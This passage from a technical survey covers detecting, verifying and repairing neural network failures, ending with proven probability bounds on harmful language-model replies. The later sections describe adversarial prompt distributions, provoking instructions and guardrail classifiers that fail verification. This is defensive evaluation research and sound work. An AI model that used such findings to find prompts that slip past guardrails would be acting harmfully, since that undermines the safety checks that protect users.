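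If the engineer inspects only images without the tag, the attribution maps cannot highlight it. For three of the four attribution methods, the faulty and sound networks' maps for such images were only weakly similar, at 0.32 to 0.42. Someone with both networks might notice the difference, but an engineer normally has only one.

The study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned half the groups about possible false signals. Besides SmoothGrad maps, some participants saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and others saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines with examples. The table gives the median ratings. A useful explanation should lower the rating for the faulty network.

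| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | **2** |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the faulty network's rating from 4 to a neutral 3, so people had some doubt about the network but didn't reject it. Influential training images lowered the sound network's rating by the same amount, so they may simply have made people more cautious. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty network, which makes sense because TCAV directly tests a suspicion that people must already have.

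*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply published the same year, proposes a score that can compare all types of explanation, and argues that some of them may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. But it also compares explanations from faulty and sound networks. This can show that an explanation contains traces of the fault, which is a necessary first step, but not that a person who sees only the faulty network will recognise them.

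*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a user study with two interpretable image classifiers, which make predictions from visual or verbal concepts. Participants mark the concepts that seem irrelevant, such as snow for a network that recognises wolves. This is easier than reading a heat map because each concept comes with a name or sample images, but participants still have to decide which concepts are spurious.

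### From single inputs to patterns of errors

A shortcut affects many inputs, so it may be easier to find by looking at many explanations together. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) built recordings in which one sound often accompanied another. They computed which moments of each clip mattered to a classifier, grouped the sounds that recurred in those moments, and had people check the groups. This reliably revealed planted shortcuts, such as relying on laughter to detect applause. A listener might ignore laughter in one explanation but would probably notice it recurring across the whole class.

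Singla, Nushi and colleagues, in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, took a similar approach to errors in large image classifiers in 2021. Their tool, Barlow, looks for visual features that go with a high error rate:

1. Run each image through a second network, trained to resist adversarial attacks, and record the activity of its last hidden layer. The units of such networks tend to respond to things people can recognise.
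2. For one class, keep the 20 units that give the most information about whether the classifier under study makes a mistake.
3. Fit a decision tree, at most three levels deep, that predicts mistakes from those units.
4. For each branch with many mistakes, show the images that activate the unit most, heat maps of where it responds, and versions of the images altered to activate it more.

On ImageNet, a standard network misclassified 30.9% of purses. Among purses that only weakly activated a unit for buckles, the error rate was 41.8%, and this group contained 64% of all purse errors. When the network predicted "Rhodesian ridgeback", a dog breed, it was wrong 20.9% of the time overall and 31.8% of the time when the unit for dog collars was only weakly active.

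Each branch of the tree defines a region of failures, but without the guarantees of a preimage method. The buckle-free group is neither an under-approximation nor an over-approximation, because the network classifies 58% of the purses in it correctly and 36% of the errors lie outside it. These percentages could also change with a different collection of photographs. But Barlow can handle networks and images far beyond what algorithms for computing preimages can, and it defines its regions by recognizable features such as buckles.

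The link between the missing buckle and the errors is also only a correlation. Purses without buckles may tend to be soft, or photographed from further away, and either of these might be what confuses the network. An engineer could check by editing the buckle out of some photographs and running the network again. Singla and colleagues list such causal tests as future work.

Two studies tested whether people understand the features. In one, 312 paid workers described 1,200 features, with five people for nearly every feature. For more than 800 features, the average ratings for both ease and confidence were above the middle of the scale. In the other, 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft each examined two groups of errors. All could describe the features in at least one group, and ten could in both. They noticed some plausible faults, including a feature for seat belts that seemed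 to respond to hair, and most often suggested collecting more varied data.

This is encouraging, but the study with practitioners had no comparison group, and each person first saw a group of errors with features that the paid workers had found easy to describe. The practitioners didn't try the fixes they proposed, so the study doesn't show whether they would have worked.

### Reasons inside the network

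The cause of a failure can also mean the computation inside the network. A verifier's proof might help identify it, since the proof follows the network's calculations layer by layer. Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, examined proofs that a classifier gives the right label for every small variation of an image. Such a proof includes a range of possible values for each unit in the last hidden layer. They ranked the units by the most each could contribute to the final score, then disconnected the less important ones as long as the verifier could still complete the proof.

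Few units remain. On a digit classifier with 100 units in that layer, two were enough on average when each pixel could vary by up to 0.02. An ordinary classifier of colour photographs needed about eleven. To see what the most important unit responded to, Banerjee and colleagues computed how its range shifted as they let each pixel vary more.

The maps differed with the training method. The proofs for ordinary networks depended partly on background pixels. Networks trained on adversarial examples relied less on the background. Networks trained to be easy to verify largely did not use the background, but they also did not use some meaningful parts of the object. Combining the two kinds of robust training gave maps that were concentrated on the object and left out less of it. Different verifiers ranked the same unit as most important in over 95% of cases.

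These results suggest that people can sometimes make sense of the features behind a proof, depending on how the network was trained. But the evidence consists mainly of heat maps of selected images, compared by eye, and it relies on gradients. Disconnecting units also changes the network, so the few that remain are enough to prove that the simplified network is robust, but not necessarily the original. A proof that depends on background pixels is still valid, but it may be a sign that the network would fail if the background changed more than the proof allows.

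Several internal explanations can fit the same behaviour. Suppose a network has two identical hidden units, A and B, which both compute $\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$. The network adds their outputs and flags any input with a positive total. Deleting either unit leaves a subcircuit that flags exactly the same inputs. So "A causes the flag" and "B causes the flag" both match the network's decisions on every possible input, and testing more inputs can't distinguish them. The full network and both subcircuits have the same preimage, so even an exact preimage can't identify the mechanism.

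Looking inside the network is of limited help. An engineer who deletes A to test whether it matters will see no change in what the network flags, and may wrongly conclude that A does nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, and cites exhaustive searches of toy networks by Méloux and colleagues that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. Deleting A and B together would reveal their shared role in this case, but the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of units.

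Because of this ambiguity, removing the one unit that an explanation identifies as the cause may not fix the failure.

### Fixing the network

Explanations seem to help with repair once someone has identified the shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared ways of correcting image classifiers that rely on shortcuts, with little data and very strong false correlations. Explanation-based methods generally did better than the others. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which generates counterfactuals for the training images and adds them to the training data to break the false correlation.

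Most of the other methods need a record of which training images contain the shortcut, and people seldom have time to make one by hand. SpRAy automates this by grouping similar attribution maps, but it struggled when the features were complex or when few images lacked the shortcut. The shortage of images without the shortcut also made it hard to tell whether a correction had worked, because the test images contained the same false correlation.

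A counterfactual can only correct the network if someone judges whether the change it makes to the image should have affected the label. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a teacher, either a person or another network, sees the original image beside the counterfactual and decides whether to add the counterfactual to the training data. The researchers also included a teacher that accepts or rejects images at random, a kind of control that studies of explanations often lack. This separates the effect of the judgement from the effect of having more training images.

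Regions allow a different kind of repair that doesn't require anyone to identify the cause. Recall the network with two ways to fail, which flags any output of 0.25 or more:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1.5) + \max(0,\; 0.5 - x_1 - x_2)$$

Suppose we multiply each hidden unit's output by a new weight $w$. The network's output is linear on each failing triangle, so it is highest at a corner. The maximum is $0.5w$, at (1, 1) for the upper triangle and at (0, 0) for the lower one. If $w$ is 0.49, the output never exceeds 0.245, so checking these two corners proves that no flagged inputs remain.

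The repair also changes the output for inputs that were never flagged. Readings that add up to 1.7 used to give a harmless 0.2 and now give 0.098. Whether the repair is an improvement depends on what the output is used for. Limiting the output may remove the danger if it controls how sharply a vehicle turns, but if it estimates how close an obstacle is, the repair has only hidden the warning.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* describes a repair that combines computed regions with retraining. The network in question is a safety certificate, which outputs a number for each state of a controlled system and marks the state as safe if the number is zero or less. A valid certificate must meet two conditions: no marked state breaks the safety rules, and every marked state leads to another marked state. The states that violate either condition form a preimage,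 and the method uses it as follows:

1. Train decision trees to find boxes that contain many violations, much as RF-ProVe does.
2. Draw states from the boxes, check each one exactly, and retrain the certificate on the real violations.
3. Repeat until several rounds pass without a new violation.
4. Ask an exact verifier to prove that none remain. If it finds one, add it to the training data and continue.

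The boxes can include harmless states, because step 2 discards them. Missing some violations is a bigger problem, but the verifier catches those at the end.

The table compares this method with one that uses gradients to search for individual violations. The middle columns give the estimated share of truly safe states that the final certificate marked as safe. The results are averages over three starting networks.

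| Task | State variables | Certified, single violations | Certified, regions | Time, single violations | Time, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Model racing car | 4 | none | 61.6% | over 9,000 s | 1,729 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

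Regions saved time on every task, although the times varied a lot between runs. They led to a much larger certified area only for the robot arm and the racing car, and the other method didn't finish on the racing car. On the pole task, the violations had curved boundaries that the box-shaped regions fitted poorly. For the robot arm, sampling states at random produced no verified certificate within 5,000 training rounds, while sampling from the boxes produced one in about 2,100, so the benefit didn't come just from having more examples.

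The researchers also used the racing car's certificate as a shield. The ordinary controller drives unless its next move would take the car outside the certified states, in which case a backup controller takes over. In five simulated runs with obstacles, the ordinary controller crashed every time, the backup alone crashed four times, and the shielded car never crashed. A physical model car with the same shield then drove around six obstacles on a new track.

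Nobody had to find out why the first certificate was wrong, which supports the view that a region can be enough for repair. But the retraining corrected only the certificate, so the ordinary controller would still crash without the shield. The certificates in the main comparison had only two layers of 32 units. Also, the proof applies to a neural network's approximation of how the system moves under the backup controller, so it holds for the real system only as far as that approximation is accurate.

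## Do the guarantees carry over to language models?

A language model takes a prompt, which is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one of these at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a marker that ends the reply. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

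$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Nobody seems to have computed the preimage of a flagged output for a model like this. Researchers have instead proved results about smaller parts of the problem, such as the replies to one prompt or the last layer of a safety filter, but none of these proofs determines which prompts lead to flagged replies.

### What changes when the input is text

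Preimage algorithms need linear inequalities on the network's scores to define the flagged outputs. No such inequalities pick out harmful text, so researchers label each reply using a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a person. A proof is then about these labels, and any labelling mistakes become errors in the specification.

Random sampling adds another complication. The model usually gives every token a probability above zero, so almost any prompt could lead to almost any reply, and the set of prompts that can produce a flagged reply is close to the set of all prompts. A more useful definition puts a threshold $\theta$ on how likely flagged replies are:

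$$p(x) = \sum_{y \in O} P(y \mid x), \qquad \text{preimage} = \{x : p(x) \ge \theta\}$$

Prompts are also discrete. A verifier for images can let each pixel vary slightly, but sentences have no equally natural small change. Inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase may preserve it even if every word is different. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) describe finding a workable neighbourhood for text as an open problem. They add that linear relaxation gives very loose bounds on transformers, the networks behind language models, because errors build up from layer to layer.

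Testing every prompt of a given length is impractical, though possible in principle because the number is finite. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens gives more than $10^{103}$ prompts of 20 tokens. The preimage is unlikely to be empty. *Fundamental limitations of alignment* (2023) proves, within its theoretical framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompts can trigger it, with a probability that increases with the prompt's length.

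Bounding $p(x)$ for a given prompt is a forward problem, much like running a network on one input. Finding the prompts for which $p(x)$ is high is the inverse problem, which preimage algorithms solve for smaller networks. The strongest guarantees for language models are all for the forward problem.

### Proven bounds for one prompt

Even the forward problem looks hopeless at first, because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, make it manageable by restricting the specification. A reply counts as flagged as soon as any opening part of it is flagged, whatever comes next. Their algorithm therefore never has to extend a flagged opening, and it can count the probability of every continuation as flagged at once. It builds a tree of partial replies by repeating three steps:

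1. Select the unfinished partial reply with the highest probability.
2. Run the model once to get the probability of each possible next token.
3. Discard the continuations that are flagged and keep the rest, marking those that end the reply as complete.

At any point, $p(x)$ is at least the total probability of the discarded openings, and at most that total plus the probability of everything still unfinished. To save time and memory, the algorithm also drops very unlikely branches, but it counts them as unfinished, so the bounds stay sound.

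Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1, and any reply that contains B is flagged. After one run of the model, the probability $p(x)$ of a flagged reply lies between 0.3 and 1. Suppose a second run shows that after A, the reply ends with probability 0.5, while the next token is B with probability 0.2 and C with 0.3. This adds $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$ to the total probability of flagged replies. The reply that ends after A is harmless and has probability $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, so $p(x)$ lies between 0.42 and 0.70.

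Suresh and colleagues call a prompt risky if the algorithm proves that at least 10% of the replies would be flagged. They tested 12 open models with up to 100 runs per prompt and replies capped at 16 to 48 tokens. Most of the prompts included instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour. The table gives the share of prompts proved risky for four of the models on two of the tasks.

| Model | Insecure code: proved risky | Average runs | Toxic text: proved risky | Average runs |
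|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 57.4% | 85.9 | 50.0% | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.6% | 92.0 | 0% | 70.8 |
| Phi-4-14B | 13.7% | 98.6 | 0% | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.8% | 98.6 | 5.7% | 98.5 |

A low percentage here doesn't prove that a model is safe. Suresh and colleagues give this warning about Llama-3.2-3B, but it applies equally to Phi-4. The algorithm stops early once its bounds are within 0.01 of each other, but for Phi-4 on toxic text it used 99 runs on average, so it almost always reached its run limit without resolving the question. The same 0% is stronger evidence of safety for Qwen3-4B, where the bounds must have closed early on many prompts.

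The algorithm is still much better than sampling at proving risk. On six of the models, it proved an average of 25.0% of the code prompts risky, compared with 8.8% for a method that sampled whole replies with ten times the budget. Sampling kept producing the same likely replies. On a task with replies of at most 16 tokens, the two methods did about equally well.

The proof is only as reliable as the test used to label replies. For toxic text, that test is a classifier called Detoxify, and a reply counts as toxic if any opening part of it scores above 0.5. A reply that quotes an insult in order to condemn it therefore counts as toxic if the classifier flags the quotation, however the reply ends. The method also needs the model's exact token probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model may not reveal.

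### Rare replies

BEAVER explores the most likely replies first, which suits common failures. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree for rare failures. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the prompt from an unrestricted model, run the model under study on both groups and subtract one group's average internal activity from the other's. The result is a direction associated with harm, and the search prioritises partial replies whose activity aligns with this direction. Each flagged reply that the search finds adds its exact probability to a lower bound on $p(x)$, so the bound is sound even if the direction guides the search poorly.

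With a budget of about 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no flagged replies in the main experiments, while the guided search nearly always found some. For a question about how to rob a bank, the guided search proved that at least $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ of Llama-3.2-3B's replies (about one in 750,000) would be flagged at one setting. Even a rate this low could matter because, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* points out, people query popular models billions of times a day.

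A lower bound on $p(x)$ can prove that a model is unsafe on a prompt, but only an upper bound can prove that it is safe. Here the upper bound is statistical and holds with 95% confidence. If none of $n$ sampled replies is flagged, it is

$$1 - 0.025^{1/n}.$$

The budget allowed only about 12 full replies from Microsoft's Phi-4, which gives an upper bound of 0.26 on the probability of a flagged reply. At one setting, the proven lower bound was $3.6 \times 10^{-34}$. These bounds are consistent both with a model that practically never produces a flagged reply and with one that does so about a quarter of the time.

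Most of the specifications are also crude. For a question about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, any reply that names one of three software tools counts as harmful, so a refusal that warns against using one of them would also count as harmful.

Other methods are purely statistical. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate how likely a given query is to produce a harmful reply. This technique makes harmful replies more common in the sample, then corrects for the oversampling. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict a lower limit on how many replies a model will give to a prompt before it gives an unsafe one.

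### From one prompt to many

Suresh and colleagues partly address the inverse problem. They drew 50 openings at random from a distribution of adversarial texts, combined each with a request for a private email address, and ran BEAVER on each combination. BEAVER proved 29 of the 50 risky for Llama-3.2-3B. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 72% for the share of the distribution that BEAVER would prove risky.

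The 43% is a useful lower limit. But 72% isn't an upper limit on the true share of risky prompts, because some of the other 21 may be risky prompts that the algorithm couldn't resolve. Suresh and colleagues also calculate that if the distribution covered 10 billion texts, 4.3 billion would be risky. This follows only if every text is equally likely.

According to *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, an article on a University of Washington website, a method called C3LLM computes similar intervals for conversations of several turns, with ChatGPT judging the replies. Such intervals show how common bad prompts are in a chosen distribution, but attackers don't pick prompts from it at random.

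Automated search can find prompts that produce a given behaviour. Each prompt it finds belongs to the behaviour's preimage and so gives a tiny under-approximation of it. Search can't show that no other such prompts exist unless it tries every prompt.

Covering every prompt is feasible only in very small neighbourhoods. A prompt of 50 tokens has about 7.5 million variants that differ in exactly one token. BEAVER averaged 13.5 seconds per prompt on the toxicity task, so checking them all one at a time would take about three years, and many checks would be inconclusive. More than $10^{13}$ variants differ in two tokens.

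For some specifications, no algorithm can judge every reply correctly. For example, no algorithm can decide for every computer program whether it will eventually do some forbidden thing. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions about what the model can write, any filter for such an undecidable policy that stops every forbidden reply must also stop infinitely many permitted ones. A sound filter therefore has to over-approximate the set of flagged outputs, but it can still be useful. If replies have a maximum length, an exact filter exists in principle, though no algorithm can construct it for every maximum.

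### A proof about the last layer

Many services use a second model, called a guardrail classifier, to detect harmful text going into or out of a language model. Kezins and colleagues trained three such classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and avoided the problems of text and size by verifying only the final layer. This layer takes a list of numbers $h$, the network's internal representation of the whole prompt, and computes

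$$f(h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The classifier reports harm if $f(h)$ is above a threshold $\tau$. The sigmoid $\sigma$ always rises with its input, so the lowest score in a region occurs where $w^\top h + b$ is lowest. If the region is a box, this is the point where each entry of $h$ is at its lower limit if its weight is positive and at its upper limit if its weight is negative. If the score there is above $\tau$, the classifier reports harm for every point in the box.

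Suppose $h$ has two entries with weights 2 and −1, and $b = 0$. If the first entry lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, the lowest sum is $2 \times 1 - 1 = 1$, and the lowest score is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. If the threshold is 0.5, this proves that the classifier flags every $h$ in the box. If the second entry can reach 3, the lowest sum is −1, the lowest score falls to about 0.27, and the proof fails. The calculation is exact and takes almost no time, even when $h$ has thousands of entries.

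Kezins and colleagues defined regions of harm by running 10,000 toxic prompts through each classifier and enclosing the prompts' representations in one box, or in several boxes around clusters. The check failed for every classifier, with one box or several and at both thresholds they tried, and they report no certified box.

This failure was inevitable for the single boxes, because the classifiers had already missed some of the 10,000 prompts. The Llama classifier scored one prompt at 0.003, far below its threshold of 0.80, and any box that contains such a prompt must fail the check. Running the classifier on the prompts is enough to find these misses, and it also shows which text was missed. The lowest-scoring point in a box is a list of numbers that nobody can turn back into a prompt, and it may not correspond to one.

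Even a certified box would be of limited use. Checking whether a prompt's representation lies in the box requires running the prompt through all the earlier layers, and the final layer can then score it directly. Knowing in advance which prompts the box covers would require computing the box's preimage under those earlier layers, which is the problem the method was designed to avoid. The boxes also fit toxic text poorly. When Kezins and colleagues built the Llama classifier's box from 9,900 toxic prompts, it contained only 23% of another 100 toxic prompts.

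They also fitted Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions to the representations and calculated the share of each distribution that lies above the threshold, which was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. The share of a fitted distribution can be very different from the share of prompts. At the same thresholds, the BERT classifier caught 86 of 100 toxic test prompts and the Llama classifier caught all 100, although the thresholds had been tuned on those prompts. With a lower threshold of 0.13, the calculated share for BERT rises to 100%, yet the BERT classifier scored one known toxic prompt at 0.07.

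### A learned set of dangerous states

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, do address the inverse problem. They use a concept from control theory, the backward reachable tube, which is the set of states from which a system will enter a failure set within a given time. An example is the set of states from which the moving object in the INVPROP experiments would hit its obstacle. For a language model, they define the state $z_t$ as the internal representation of the latest token at one layer, and a failure as text that a classifier labels offensive.

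They assume that the software always picks the likeliest token, so each prompt has exactly one continuation. Let $\ell(z_t)$ be 0.5 minus the classifier's estimated probability that the text so far is offensive. The lowest value that $\ell$ will reach by the final step $T$ is

$$V(z_t) = \min_{t \le s \le T} \ell(z_s),$$

and the tube is the set of states where $V(z) \le 0$.

Karnik and Bansal can't compute this set exactly in a space with so many dimensions, so they train another network to predict $V$ from examples. The learned set is neither an under-approximation nor an over-approximation, because the network can both include points that don't belong and miss points that do. For Llama2-7b, the network flagged 98.5% of the completions that became offensive, but also 25% of the harmless ones. On one test set, about 14% of Llama2-7b's completions were offensive. At that rate, only about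 39% of flags would be correct.

More training may not remove all of these errors. The representation of one token at one layer leaves out some of the information that determines the rest of the text, so two similar representations can have different continuations.

The learned set has a practical advantage over a certified box, because it predicts text that the model hasn't written yet. Across five language models, the first correct alarm came after 7 to 12 tokens on average. An operator can use such alarms to stop a reply early, but their absence doesn't prove that a prompt is safe.

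### Attributions to features inside the model

Most of the attributions in earlier sections score pixels or words, but researchers studying language models often want to score internal features instead. These features can come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of directions in a model's internal activity, only a few of which are active at once. People can often recognise what these directions respond to.

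Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP*, tested whether SHAP, which divides credit for an output among features, identifies the internal features that matter. They used GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model that is tiny by current standards, and one-sentence film reviews:

1. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the features whether a review was positive.
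2. They used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's prediction, averaged over 2,000 reviews.
3. They raised each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

The size of a feature's SHAP score correlated weakly with the size of its effect, at 0.256 for a linear probe and 0.279 for a small neural network probe. The two did not agree significantly on direction, with correlations of −0.054 and −0.157. For the neural network probe, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them describes the model correctly.

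SHAP explained the probe here, but the test measured GPT-2. A probe can use information that the language model contains but doesn't use, so SHAP's explanation could be exactly right for the probe and wrong for the model. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a probe to explain a model, but not necessarily a fault in SHAP.

The averaging probably also contributed to the poor result for direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average activity in the 2,000 reviews and in 100 reference reviews. Both groups came from random splits of the same dataset, so the sign of this difference is largely due to chance. The probe's weights alone, which don't involve this difference, had a 0.41 correlation with the direction of the effects. When Xie and Al-Moubayed scored features separately for each review, the correlation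 with direction was positive but still weak, between 0.09 and 0.14.

### Editing the prompt

A counterfactual for a prompt is an edited version that no longer gets a flagged reply. For the earlier networks, a single run could check this. A language model samples its replies at random, so a flagged reply can disappear by luck, and the edit must instead be shown to lower the probability of a flagged reply. BEAVER could prove this if its upper bound on that probability for the edited prompt were below its lower bound for the original.

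Xie and Al-Moubayed tested attributions using small edits with a known effect. They either deleted the one word that carried a sentence's sentiment or added a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions. They then tested how well SHAP identified the internal features whose activity had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions.

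Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each changing too little to detect. Zhou, Booth and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in images, where attribution maps were better at showing the presence of a watermark than the effect of its absence. An attribution might therefore miss the cause when a model gives a dangerous answer because the prompt lacked a warning.

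An edit can also give a misleading result if it produces text unlike anything in the model's training data. Madsen and colleagues address this by changing the training. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in tokens hidden behind a mask, so a prompt with a masked token is a familiar input. Its score for each possible output token is also an exact sum,

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

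where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of a concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts leave unexplained. Removing a concept at this stage changes the score by exactly its contribution. The performance cost seems moderate. Steerling-8B's average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

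Like the guardrail proof, the sum is exact because the last step of the calculation is linear. It shows how the concepts produced the score, but not how the prompt activated them. The concepts' names can also mislead. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Its contribution to the score would be correct, but a reader would draw the wrong conclusion about what influenced the output.
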